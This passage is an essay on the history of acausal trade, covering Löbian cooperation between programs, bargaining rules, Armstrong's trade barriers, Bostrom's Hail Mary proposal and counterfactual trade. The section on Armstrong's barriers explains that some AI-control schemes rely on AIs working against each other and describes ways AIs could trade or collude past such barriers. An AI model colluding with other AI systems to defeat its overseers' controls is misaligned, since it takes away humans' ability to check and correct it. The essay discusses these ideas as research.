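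Limiting the depth of the simulations doesn't solve the problem. If each agent stops after a hundred layers, it has to assume what the agent at the bottom does. If it assumes defection, the agent one layer up defects in response, and so on to the top. If it assumes cooperation, every agent cooperates, but only because somebody wrote that assumption in.

Newcomb's problem avoids the regress because the predictor's choice doesn't depend on what you predict. Superrational players avoid it because they expect to reach the same answer, so they don't need to model each other. Neither solution works for two agents who reason differently and each want to know what the other will do.

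### Programs that can read each other's code

Game theorists had found a way around the regress for computer programs by the 1980s. Two people each submit a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. A program can compare that code with its own and cooperate only if the two are identical. It doesn't have to simulate anything, and no opponent can exploit it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). But two programs that implement the same idea in slightly different code will defect against each other.

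In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev asked whether very different programs could cooperate, such as an AI that humans had built and an "extraterrestrial crystalloid AI". Each of his programs checks every possible proof up to some enormous length, without running the other program, and cooperates if it finds a proof that both make the same move. Slepnev thought the programs would cooperate, but he had been studying the relevant logic for only four days and warned that his proof might be wrong.

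Barasz and colleagues use a simpler program called FairBot, and credit Slepnev with the result. FairBot cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When FairBot plays FairBot, you might expect both to defect, since each is waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate and neither seems able to go first. In fact both cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal proof systems that include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers:

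*If a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it can prove P.*

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for those statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the sentence means only that the system's proofs are reliable, so one might expect the system to be able to prove it for every P.

Slepnev's written-out solution, which he posted under the name Cousin it, closely follows the proof of the theorem. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P."

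1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove that if L is provable, P is true, because that is what L means.
2. The system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof of L.
3. From these two results the system can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
4. We assumed that if P is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. But step 4 is L itself, and we have just proved it. So L is provable, and therefore P is true and provable.

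Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and let □ mean "it is provable that".

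1. □B → A and □A → B, from the way each program works.
2. □(A and B) → □A and □B, since a proof of both is a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → A and B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use different proof systems, as long as the systems have enough in common to carry out this argument. Neither program has to go first, because each can prove the whole pattern of cooperation at once.

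The FairBots can't reach mutual defection in the same way. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a June 2013 post announcing the paper he had co-written, LaVictoire explains that both programs search for proofs of the same outcome, so a short proof that one cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does. FairBot defects only if it finds no proof of cooperation. To prove in advance that it will find none, the system would have to prove its own consistency, since a contradiction would let it prove anything, and no consistent system of this kind can do that.

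The difference between what is true and what a program can prove confused many of Slepnev's readers. One asked how his program would play against a rock that always defects. If the program defects too, their moves match, so it seems that it should have cooperated. Slepnev replied that if it had cooperated, it would have found a proof that the moves matched, which would be false. So if its proof system is sound, it defects. We can see that the moves match, but the program can't use our reasoning because it can't prove that its own proof system is sound.

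### Cooperating only with those who respond to you

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does, though it would do better by defecting. LaVictoire objected that anything in nature that doesn't predict you can look like an unconditional cooperator, and that you don't want your agent "making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall".

Barasz and colleagues give the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so with suitable payoffs it "cooperates" with her. She has no reason to cooperate in return by infecting her friends. If the virus could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly, she might have a reason to negotiate with it.

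They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it uses a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates, and no opponent can exploit it.

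The same distinction rules out many possible partners for trade between universes, because only agents whose help depends on ours can be parties to a bargain. If distant aliens would help us whatever we did, we would have no reason to do anything in return, unless we already cared about them.

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it. TrollBot, one of the paper's examples, cooperates with a program if and only if it can prove that the program cooperates with one that always defects. Nesov's critics made much the same point when they invented No-mega. Barasz and colleagues expect that such perverse opponents wouldn't arise naturally, but they leave open how to make that claim precise.

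### A partner whose code you must guess

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single round, and they answer "no, not yet". Their programs exchange source code perfectly and may need impossibly long computations. The researchers think people's ability to read one another barely resembles this.

Slepnev guessed that the proof his programs need would have a length of about 10,000, so a program that tried every shorter proof first would have to check about 2^10,000 of them. A commenter estimated that a home computer could search exhaustively up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500. Better search methods could find the proof sooner by trying more plausible proofs first.

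In *loebian cooperation version 2* (May 2012), Slepnev also addressed whether a search with a finite limit would succeed, using programs that stop searching for proofs at a fixed length. Two different programs of the right kind still cooperate if their limits are high enough, and neither programmer could do better by submitting something else. Commenters found gaps in his estimates of proof length, which he mostly accepted. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019) later extended the theorem to systems with limited computing resources.

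People who write programs for such games often use cruder methods. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, recalled a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you". He thought this didn't quite make sense but could be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation.

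Two agents in different universes face a more basic problem, because neither has the other's code. A can write down a program that B might be, and prove that this program would cooperate if it had A's code, but that isn't evidence that anyone runs the program. Since B doesn't have A's code, B's decision depends on what B guesses about A. Each has to guess what the other is like and how the other will guess.

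FairBot makes this a little easier because its cooperation depends on how its opponent behaves, not on the wording of its opponent's code, so A needn't guess every line of B. A may only need to expect that many agents elsewhere will help anyone they can prove would help them in return. *acausal normalcy*, a much later post, likewise argues that agents do better to write arguments or proofs about each other than to run simulations, because proofs take far less computation.

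But a guess is only probable, and FairBot either has a proof or doesn't. Barasz and colleagues list replacing proof with probability as an open problem, and warn that it brings in all the complications of bargaining. For example, the proofs don't show whether A should do 60% of its share, all of it or nothing if it thinks B is 60% likely to reciprocate.

### Would every trading AI want the same thing?

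In June 2012, a LessWrong contributor posted an argument from a Seattle meetup. Its first premise was that the universe is so big that intelligent life arises in many places, most of them too far apart for the inhabitants ever to meet. Its second was that timeless or updateless decision theory is correct, so many civilizations build AIs that follow something like it. These AIs would start with very different goals because their makers evolved differently.

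Each AI could study the universe, estimate what goals the others have, and trade with them acausally. Because there are so many others, each would bargain away most of its influence over its own region. The contributor suggested that all the AIs would then act as if they shared one utility function that combined all their goals, and that the wishes of an AI's makers would have only a small effect on what it did. Wei Dai had reached a similar conclusion about possible worlds in 2009, but in this proposal all the traders actually exist.

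This surprised the contributor, who asked where the argument went wrong. One reply was that it doesn't, because the same is true of ordinary trade. By the Coase theorem, a result in economics, people who can bargain perfectly will maximize a single measure of welfare, in which each person's wishes are weighted by what they brought to the bargain. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, later showed something similar for cooperation between universes, where all the cooperators have to maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions to reach an outcome that nobody can improve without making someone else worse off.

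Even when they act on the same sum, an AI in a region with plenty of space would do different things from one in a region with plenty of time. More importantly, the argument doesn't explain why the AIs would want to trade.

Suppose there are a thousand AIs with a galaxy each. Each AI cares only about how many galaxies serve its own goal, wherever they are, and every galaxy can serve any goal equally well. An AI acting alone gets one galaxy. If the AIs pool their galaxies and share them equally, each gets a thousandth of a thousand galaxies, which is also one, so none of them gains.

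Suppose instead that each AI values a galaxy at the square root of its share, so that the first small share matters most. An AI that keeps only its own galaxy gets a value of 1. If it pools and receives 1/1,000 of each of 1,000 galaxies, it gets 1,000 × √(1/1,000), or about 32. The argument therefore requires that the AIs care about what happens in places they will never reach, and that they want some variety or differ in what they can do with few resources.

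A commenter made a related criticism, that giving up control of your own region for a small say everywhere is a poor bargain. The commenter thought AIs would do better to trade away their influence over faraway places, since the locals care about those places more. Our AI would then leave alone the baby-eating aliens in one of Yudkowsky's stories, and another species' AI would not abolish human pain. This treaty makes sense between civilizations that might expand until they meet, but a promise not to interfere is worthless between civilizations that can never affect each other.

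Someone else worried that the AI would assign a high probability to the existence of a horrible alien species and agree to wipe out humanity in exchange for the aliens' AI wiping out the aliens. An AI that served human wishes wouldn't normally accept, because the deal would benefit humans only if they preferred being dead in a universe without those aliens to being alive in a universe with them.

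The most serious objection was that an AI may not be able to work out what the other agents want. The contributor suggested that the AI could predict what sorts of planets there are and how life might evolve on them. Another participant found this more plausible than they had expected, but replied that an AI could act on its predictions only if alien goals fall into recognizable clusters. A cluster would have to be specific enough to act on and probable enough to matter beside humanity's goals, which the AI knows by direct observation. The participant doubted that anyone could find such clusters by "sitting in a darkened room and thinking really hard".

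The contributor answered that the probability of a goal matters less than the expected resources of AIs with that goal. A one in a thousand chance of a million AIs with a goal, for example, counts as much as a thousand such AIs for certain. The other participant accepted that the size of a cluster matters but complained that these numbers were made up, since one could as easily imagine a goal that occurs nine times in ten and has "a gajillion instances".

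Both were right, because a large universe can make up for a small probability, but nobody knows the probabilities, and an AI that guessed them wrongly would use its resources on goals that nobody has. Human preferences might limit the damage. Someone in the discussion pointed out that people may care especially about those who already exist, in which case an AI that served human preferences wouldn't give up much of humanity's future for distant resources.

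In a 2017 post, Armstrong examined a more extreme agreement, which covers all possible agents and which each agent should keep without taking its own existence into account. He thought the arguments for this only superficially resembled those for timeless and updateless decision theory. The 2012 argument doesn't need such a strong agreement, since all of its traders are real.

### Dividing the gains without talks

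Two agents that know each other's goals and can rely on each other still have to carry out the same bargain. Dai had raised this problem with Nesov in 2009, and Barasz and colleagues also left it open. Their methods can get two programs to cooperate when there is one obvious way to do so, but don't help the programs choose when a game has several good outcomes.

Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a deal. These usually start from a *default point*, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the default. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best deal that gives both sides the same fraction of the most each could gain.

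Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a third rule in *Gains from trade* (2013) because he was worried about differences in power. In his example, a galactic republic meets a slug that may or may not own a leaf. Putting their preferences on some common scale and weighting them equally would mean devoting much of the galaxy to the slug.

Armstrong thought of trade as offering the other side some control over your decisions, so he measured each side's gains against what it would gain by controlling the other completely. The default counts as 0 and complete control as 1, and both sides maximize the sum of their scores. He called this the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution. Controlling the slug would gain the republic only one leaf, so a single leaf moves the republic's score from 0 to 1. The slug would need a galaxy to move its score as far, because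 that is what it would gain by controlling the republic. Maximizing the sum therefore serves almost only the republic's wishes.

The three rules can easily disagree. Suppose A and B can choose between these deals, in which each gain is a percentage of the most that side could get:

| | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deal 1** | 60% | 60% | 120% | 0.36 |
| **Deal 2** | 50% | 78% | 128% | 0.39 |
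| **Deal 3** | 35% | 95% | 130% | 0.33 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks deal 1, the Nash rule deal 2 and Armstrong's rule deal 3. If A and B could talk, they might argue and then settle on one. But they are in separate universes, so A may carry out its part of deal 1, the best deal for A, while B carries out its part of deal 3. Each then does the least that any of the three deals requires of it.

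Armstrong argued for his rule because you don't know whom you will meet. If you are as likely to be in A's position as in B's, you get 65% on average from deal 3 and 60% from deal 1. He accepted that a side might sometimes end up worse off under his rule than with no deal. But if it gained half of its maximum in one encounter and lost a quarter of its maximum in another, it would still come out ahead on average.

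Wei Dai soon found cases where Armstrong's rule gives results that look absurd. In one, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values anything beyond his first unit at only a ninth of the rate, and gets no value from anything beyond 1.9 units. The most Bob could gain from controlling Alice is therefore 0.1, while Alice could gain 1 from controlling Bob. Armstrong's rule multiplies Bob's gains by ten to put them on the same scale as Alice's. Each extra unit then counts for 10/9 in Bob's hands and 1 in Alice's, so Bob gets 1.9 units and Alice keeps 0.1, even though Bob values the extra resource far less.

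In Dai's other case, Alice and Carol both value every unit equally, and Alice owns slightly more. Armstrong's rule gives everything to whichever of them owns more, so Alice gets it all. Another commenter noticed that under this rule Alice would have to refuse a gift that made them both richer if it put Carol ahead.

Armstrong replied that any rule that maximizes a sum tends to go to extremes when both sides value resources in strict proportion to their amount, which is rare in practice. He also said that agents could restrict the rule to deals in which nobody loses, though he thought they would do worse on average. His average assumes that an agent knows nothing about its likely partners. Most agents have some idea of how they compare with others, and one that knew it was usually the slightly poorer party would expect to lose everything repeatedly.

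Treutlein, in an appendix to his 2023 paper, rejected Armstrong's rule for cooperation between universes. He argued that a bargain should leave every party better off, which the rule doesn't guarantee, and that the rule doesn't stop some parties from leaving a larger bargain to make their own. He also disputed the appeal to sums, because the Nash solution maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' interests too, as does any deal that can't be improved for one side without hurting another. Uncertainty about partners is no reason to abandon the Nash solution either, because agents can apply it to their expected gains over all the partners they might have.

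Treutlein's objections are strong for agents that can't talk. An agent has no reason to join a bargain it expects to lose from, and nobody can hold it to one. He suggested the Nash solution as a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Several plausible principles lead to it, so distant agents might think of it independently. But he didn't claim to have settled the question. The Nash solution depends on what counts as the default, which is unclear when agents never actually bargain. With several parties, a smaller group can also sometimes do better by leaving the bargain.

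### Breaking a trade with the next universe

Armstrong also looked for ways to prevent acausal trade. Some of his ideas for controlling AIs relied on AIs working against each other, and these ideas would fail if the AIs could trade instead. In *Acausal trade barriers*, he admitted he was still confused by acausal trade and used a simple case he understood better.

Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. They can't affect each other, and they are identical apart from their goals and locations. Each can either cooperate by making ten of what the other wants or defect by making one of what it wants itself. Since they reason identically, they will both cooperate or both defect. Each gets ten of what it wants if they cooperate and one if they defect, so both cooperate.

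Armstrong then supposes that an event, X, almost always switches Clippy on but has a tiny chance of failing. He changes Clippy's goal from the number of paperclips to the number of paperclips minus the number there would have been if X had failed. He makes the same change to Stapley's goal.

| | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclips** | 10 | 1 |
| **Paperclips if X had failed** | 10 | 0 |
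| **Clippy's new score** | 0 | 1 |

If Clippy had never been switched on, Stapley wouldn't have known and would still have made its ten paperclips. Clippy therefore gets credit only for the paperclip it makes itself, which wouldn't otherwise exist. Both agents now do better by defecting.

One reader objected that anybody who can rewrite an agent's goals can obviously make it defect. Armstrong answered that he hadn't removed the ten paperclips by hand. The subtraction removes whatever the agent gains through acausal trade, even if nobody knows what that is, and leaves what it achieves by its own actions. Another reader pointed out that an agent might get around the barrier by replacing others with agents it had made, so that everything they produced counted as its own work.

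The method depends on the other party not finding out whether X happened. In *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019), Armstrong reported that his method works against a copy of you in the next universe but fails against a copy in the next room. It fails there because you and the copy will interact afterwards, even though you can't influence each other's decisions.

This matters because Stapley, if moved into the next room, could make the ten paperclips only after seeing that Clippy came on. If X had failed, there would have been no paperclips, so Clippy's score for cooperating is 10 − 0 = 10, and cooperating is again worthwhile. He proposed keeping the name "fully" acausal trade for cases in which the agents' futures never meet.

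The people who run a simulation can see whether X happened inside it and reward a simulated agent accordingly, as a neighbour could, so the subtraction wouldn't protect an AI from an offer like Nelson's or Matolcsi's. Armstrong considered defining the AI's goal to count only worlds that follow the known laws of physics, which would leave simulators with little to offer. He acknowledged that an AI that ignores the possibility that it is in a simulation will make mistakes if it is in one.

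## Bostrom's Hail Mary proposal and Cotton-Barratt's counterfactual trade, 2014 to 2016

Armstrong looked for ways to stop AIs from trading with partners they would never meet. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), his director at Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considered building an AI that would be eager to make such trades. He meant this as a fallback in case nobody worked out in time how to make an AI want what humanity wants. Three months later another Oxford researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggested that people may already make similar trades when they imagine changing places with somebody else.

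### Following the lead of alien AIs

Bostrom's paper is about choosing the goals of a very capable AI, rather than limiting what it can do. Programmers know how to write down some goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, but an AI with such a goal is unlikely to be safe. A goal like humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want on reflection, might turn out well, but nobody knows how to program it.

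Bostrom named the Hail Mary proposal after the long, desperate pass in American football. The AI would aim to follow the lead of other superintelligent AIs that may exist elsewhere in the multiverse. Some civilizations may have succeeded in giving their AIs good values. If a few of those AIs have values close to ours, or think that an AI should respect the species that made it, the outcome could be far better than a universe full of paperclips.

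In the original version, our AI would work out what alien AIs build and then build the same things. It couldn't know exactly what they build, so it would need to know which approximations are good enough. We think a large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rank them the other way round. The programmers would also have to define space, time and matter in code.

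In another version, instead of copying, our AI predicts how an alien AI would respond to a hypothetical message that describes our AI's situation and asks for the source code of a program to run. Our AI then runs that program. An alien superintelligence would be much better than we are at expressing values in code, so its program might carry out our civilization's wishes. It might also simply serve the alien AI. To improve the odds, our AI could collect many such programs and have them negotiate a joint proposal while sealed off from the world. But programmers would have to write code that finds superintelligent agents in our AI's model of the universe, before that model exists.

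In a cruder version, our AI looks for "beacons" that alien AIs have actually built for AIs like ours to find. The aliens wouldn't know who was looking, so they couldn't do much for particular people on Earth. They might also waste enormous resources competing to build the most noticeable beacon.

### A goal that makes an AI easy to trade with

Bostrom's new idea was to use acausal trade. He proposed giving our AI a *porous* value, one that covers a very large volume of space but takes few resources to satisfy in any one part of it. For example, the AI might want at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region roughly as large as the part of the universe we can observe. A cookie could be a particular one-megabyte data file. Our AI can make a cookie here with almost no resources but can't make one anywhere else. An alien AI can make one in its own region just as easily, and in return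 our AI would do some of what the alien AI wants here.

Suppose our AI controls a hundred galaxies, and nine alien AIs in other regions each want some of them used for their own purposes. If our AI wants as many paperclips as possible, no matter where they are, it will give up eleven galaxies only in return for at least eleven galaxies' worth of paperclips elsewhere. An alien AI that is no better than ours at making paperclips gains nothing from that trade.

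Suppose instead that our AI gets one point for each region that contains a cookie and nothing for extra cookies. Once it makes a cookie at home, it has one point and can't use its hundred galaxies to earn another. Each of the nine alien AIs can give it a point using only a speck of dust. In return, our AI would gladly let each of them have eleven galaxies, keep one, and finish with ten points.

The trade works because the AI's returns diminish as sharply as possible, with a second cookie in the same region worth nothing, but it still wants something it can't get by itself. A goal that is easy to satisfy isn't enough. Nelson's imaginary rogue AI wanted one calculation to 400 decimal places, which it could finish by itself, so it would have had no reason to trade with anyone far away.

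Bostrom thought bargaining had an advantage over having our AI copy what aliens build. Aliens who wished us well would know nothing about the particular people alive on Earth, but our AI would. The aliens could use their bargaining power to get our AI to look after those people.

### How far a little porosity goes

The porous value doesn't have to be the AI's only goal. Let U₁ be the main goal that the programmers try to specify, and let U₂ be the porous one, measured from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of alien AIs that have made a cookie. Bostrom suggests combining them like this:

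U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂ if U₁ is zero or more,

U = U₁(1 + γ − γU₂) + εU₂ if U₁ is negative.

The number γ sets how much the cookies matter. If γ is 0.1, a positive U₁ counts for up to 10% more when every alien AI has made a cookie. The second line covers negative values of U₁, which a larger multiplier would make worse. In that case, more cookies lower the multiplier from 1.1 to 1. The term with ε, a tiny number, makes cookies matter to the AI even when U₁ is exactly zero.

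The mixture insures against a mistake in U₁. The programmers might aim for humanity's extrapolated volition and accidentally produce a paperclip maximizer. Nesov had hoped that such an AI would trade with other worlds of its own accord, but Bostrom thought it might not, because it might value only paperclips it had made itself or be built to dismiss far-fetched possibilities about its situation. An AI that also wants cookies would still have a reason to please alien AIs.

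In Bostrom's example, the failed AI controls 10^11 galaxies, and no alien AI would make a cookie without a trade. He says the AI would give up as many as 10^9 galaxies to persuade 1% of the alien AIs to make one. But his formula gives about 10^8, because with γ at 0.1, raising U₂ by one percentage point raises U by only a tenth of one percent. He then supposes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of the gains from the trade, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry only 1% of the weight within that group. Starting from 10^8, these assumptions leave 100 galaxies for humanity, rather than the 1,000 Bostrom gives.

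Either number would be a very good outcome for people who had lost control of the universe to a paperclip maximizer. But the three 1% figures are illustrative, and nobody knows whether any alien AIs are friendly to species like ours. The argument also assumes that human values are satiable, so that a hundred galaxies is nearly as good for us as a hundred billion, and that acausal trade works out in a generally cooperative way. Bostrom replies that a good future may require cooperative acausal trade whether or not anybody tries a Hail Mary.

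### Hoping that other civilizations do likewise

Bostrom also gives what he calls a contractarian reason for sharing influence with alien AIs, meaning one that appeals to terms different parties could agree on. He thinks sharing may be good in itself. Other civilizations may also decide to share, and he suggests that the probability of this perhaps "would be increased if we decided to take such a cooperative path".

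We can't cause that probability to increase, because the other civilizations may be in regions that no signal from us will ever reach, and many of them will have built their AIs already. But our choice can give us evidence about theirs. If we think hard about the problem and decide to share, civilizations in a similar position that think along similar lines are more likely to have decided the same. This is Hofstadter's reasoning about players who will all reach the same answer, applied to whole civilizations. A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning, which Bostrom leaves implicit and qualifies with a "perhaps".

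The link is also weaker than the one the cookie trade relies on. Superintelligent AIs might be able to predict each other very well, but the people who build them can't and have only a rough resemblance to rely on. Suppose each civilization that shares gives up a tenth of its AI's influence, divided equally among all civilizations, and our sharing makes each of the others ten percentage points more likely to share. We give up a tenth and can expect an extra hundredth in return. Even if everybody's choice matched ours perfectly, we would only get our tenth back, and we would come out ahead only if we valued a little influence in many places more than the same amount at home. Because the resemblance is so loose, most of the case for porous values has to come from the insurance they provide.

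### Designing the cookie

The cookie recipe should be easy for us to program, and a superintelligence should need few resources to make the cookie. The recipe should be hard for other civilizations at our level to discover, because they might otherwise make cookies by accident. It should be easy for a superintelligence to guess, or nobody would know what our AI wanted. The cookie should also be something that superintelligences wouldn't produce as a side effect of other work.

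Bostrom thought a data file was the best candidate. A superintelligence could make a septillion different files if each took no more resources than a floppy disk, so it would only need to narrow down the possibilities rather than identify the exact file. He therefore suggested looking for a moderately obscure Schelling point.

He also explains why it would not work to define the cookie as the human genome, within a margin that covers all of us. The aim would be for our AI to trade only with partners likely to share our values, since AIs built by creatures like us could find the recipe in their makers' cells and AIs with alien makers could not. In a small universe, though, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody could make the cookie. A universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA would also contain species with almost every other kind, and many of them would have had the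 same idea. Almost any genome that an alien AI made at random would then be the cookie that some young AI was waiting for, so the recipe would no longer select partners that resemble us.

Counting the cookies also causes problems. If U₂ is the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and only one volume in 10^200 contains a superintelligence, then all the superintelligences together can hardly change U₂, and our AI will ignore it. Bostrom therefore considers the fraction of *superintelligences* that make a cookie. That gives an alien AI a reason to create many copies of itself so that it counts for more, and rival AIs might use as many resources competing in this way as they stood to gain. He suggests counting only AIs that arose independently of any other AI, though an AI could still increase its share by preventing others from arising.

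Our AI also has limited influence to give away, so if a vast number of alien AIs make cookies, each one's share may be so small that making a cookie is barely worthwhile. Bostrom suggests a "catchment area", such as the *N* nearest AIs, outside which our AI doesn't care about cookies.

There may also be many other AIs like ours that want cookies. If alien AIs already make every plausible kind of cookie to trade with the others, our AI will get the cookies it wants anyway and has no reason to give anything in return. If every AI like ours therefore gives nothing, no cookies get made, so these AIs might settle on giving something only rarely. To prevent this, Bostrom would count a cookie only if an alien AI made it in order to trade with ours. One test is whether there is one more cookie of our type than there would have been if our AI had wanted a different type.

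Each repair is reasonable, but together they undermine the proposal's purpose. Bostrom wanted a goal simple enough to program when human values are too complicated. With the repairs, programmers would have to define a superintelligence, independent origin, nearness, and what would have happened if our AI had had a different goal. That may still be easier than defining human happiness, but it is much harder than checking for a one-megabyte file.

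### Mixing several goals

Bostrom argues that combining goals could be worthwhile even without any trade, and calls this *utility diversification*. He compares it with an AI's starting beliefs. Programmers who aren't sure which starting assumptions are best could give the AI a mixture, so that it doesn't begin by treating a true hypothesis as impossible. Similarly, if we are satisfied by a modest share of a huge universe, it matters more that the AI gives some weight to our values than that it gives no weight to anything else. The other goals have to be harmless, though. If they are at worst neutral, we lose only a fraction of the resources, but a cruel goal could lead to something much worse than a universe full of paperclips.

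This argument is weaker for values that can't be satisfied so easily. A hedonistic utilitarian thinks one more happy mind adds the same value whether there are already ten or ten billion, so giving away half the universe loses half the value. Bostrom argues that she still has a reason to mix values, because one object can sometimes serve two goals. Suppose the world's value depends on how many duck-like things it contains, but we don't know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If we pick a meaning at random, we have an even chance of getting everything or nothing. If the AI values both, it may find something that walks and quacks nearly as well as possible, and we get most of the value whichever meaning is right.

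Partners in different universes can also benefit when the same object satisfies both. A 2017 series of posts, titled *Acausal Trade* like the wiki article, describes an ideal trade in which one agent likes staples, the other likes green objects, and both decide to make green staples. Neither gives up much, so each needs less confidence that the other will do its part.

### Trading with the person you might have been

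Bostrom's proposal requires superintelligent traders. Cotton-Barratt, whom Bostrom thanks in his paper, looked for a kind of acausal trade that people could manage. He posted *Counterfactual trade* on LessWrong under the username owencb (2015), describing it as rough notes that assumed acausal trade basically works.

In an example that is not Cotton-Barratt's, Beth has broken her leg and Alan is well. Doing her shopping would leave Alan worse off by 1 and Beth better off by 5. Alan can easily imagine the reverse situation, in which his leg is broken and Beth is healthy. If that healthy Beth could be doing the injured Alan's shopping, they have something to trade. Alan helps the injured Beth, which the healthy Beth wants, and the healthy Beth helps the injured Alan, which the healthy Alan wants. Each has to care about their own counterpart in the other situation and be able to think of the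 other's situation.

Cotton-Barratt pointed out that this trade produces something like the Golden Rule. Drescher had reached a similar rule by considering other people who face the same choice as you, whereas Cotton-Barratt's traders are the same two people with their positions reversed. Cotton-Barratt said only that the trade could explain why people have the rule.

He thought it could also explain why people feel less obliged to those further away from them. You can easily imagine changing places with a neighbour, and you expect that the neighbour could do the same if your positions were reversed. This is harder with someone from a very different community, so you should be less confident that the trade will go through, and your help has to benefit them more, compared with what you give up, before you offer it.

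If this is right, social changes that make it easier to imagine being somebody else should lead us to help a wider range of people. Cotton-Barratt thought there was a testable prediction here but hadn't worked it out. Testing it would be difficult, because the same changes would presumably also increase our sympathy for those people and our chance of dealing with them again.

### A morality made of many bargains

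Cotton-Barratt speculated that counterfactual trade could lead to something close to an objective morality. The more counterfactual people you trade with, the more your actions serve an average of everyone's interests. In a large enough group, a single member can hardly shift the average, and many different agents would end up with the same average. Dai had reached a similar compromise in 2009 by thinking about intelligent agents in all possible worlds.

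The result resembles the moral theory in which fair rules are those that people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. But everybody counts behind the veil, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's version people count only as far as they would trade too, and those with more power to affect the world count for more. Someone who can't or won't trade matters only if a trader cares about them. That leaves infants, animals and the very poor in a weak position, as Drescher's argument left hens.

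He pointed out that this is a difference in how people act, not in what they value. A utilitarian who trades will do less for non-traders than she would have done alone, but her partners elsewhere will do more for them, so she isn't betraying her principles. That reassures a utilitarian who is sure that her partners exist, but if they don't, the non-traders near her just get less help.

### Real counterparts and imagined ones

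Cotton-Barratt gave two reasons for counterfactual trade. One is that the counterparts may be real. A large enough multiverse contains people very like Alan and Beth in many situations, including some where Alan has the broken leg and a healthy Beth can help him. The Alan in this world may care about those other Alans, and when he does Beth's shopping, he has reason to think that theirs gets done too.

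Trade of this sort is usually hard because there are so many worlds. Alan would have to estimate how common each kind of world is, what people in it want, and whether they are likely to think of his. There may be a world where Alan is a fisherman and Beth is his queen, but nobody in it has any reason to think of a man deciding whether to do some shopping. Trade is easier with the world where Alan was injured instead of Beth. When Alan sees Beth limping, he naturally thinks that it could have been him. When the healthy Beth in the other world sees the injured Alan, she thinks that it could have been her, which is the case in Alan's world. Each can therefore predict that the other exists and is thinking of them. A *salient* counterfactual like this is a Schelling point that picks out a small set of worlds whose inhabitants can identify each other.

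His other reason is that imagining the reversal may be a good rule for making decisions, whether or not Alan believes that an injured Alan exists anywhere. No human being could work out the ideal way to cooperate with everyone who reasons like them, but it is easy to ask what you would want if you changed places. Cotton-Barratt thought this would come closer to the ideal than other rules that are as easy to follow. In this case the healthy Beth is imaginary, and Alan benefits from real people who follow the same rule.

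Alan receives nothing from a nonexistent world in either case. This makes Cotton-Barratt's proposal more modest than Nesov's, in which an agent makes sacrifices for a world that never came about and counts that world's return favour as a gain. The introduction to the 2017 series *Acausal Trade* also avoids Nesov's stronger claim by setting aside any duty to the goals you would have had if things had gone differently, though it warns that including such duties could radically change the nature of the trade. Bostrom's scheme also needs real partners, because U₂ counts cookies that alien AIs actually make.

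### Objections to counterfactual trade

One commenter, gjm, asked what it means to reverse two people's positions. For example, a white slave owner in the early nineteenth-century United States might be deciding how to treat the people he has enslaved. His society made people slaves or owners along racial lines, so there is hardly any possible world like his except that he is the slave and one of them is the owner. Changing enough to make that reversal possible would turn both him and the enslaved person into different people.

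Cotton-Barratt agreed that the reversal is underspecified, as many counterfactuals are. He said that when a reversal is harder to construct, people will be less confident that they have a partner, so the benefit will have to be larger relative to what they give up before they trade. He added that the reversal needn't be exact, since the owner could trade with a world in which the other man has power over him in some other way.

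The second answer helps, because the trade only requires that each can do something for the other. The first shows a limit of the theory, which predicts that people feel least obliged to those whose position they find hardest to imagine being in. That may be accurate, but it makes the owner's failure of imagination a reason for him to do less. How common the counterparts are also matters, if they are real. If worlds like the owner's are a thousand times as common as worlds where the other man has power over him, kindness in those rare worlds can do him little good on average, however vividly he imagines them.

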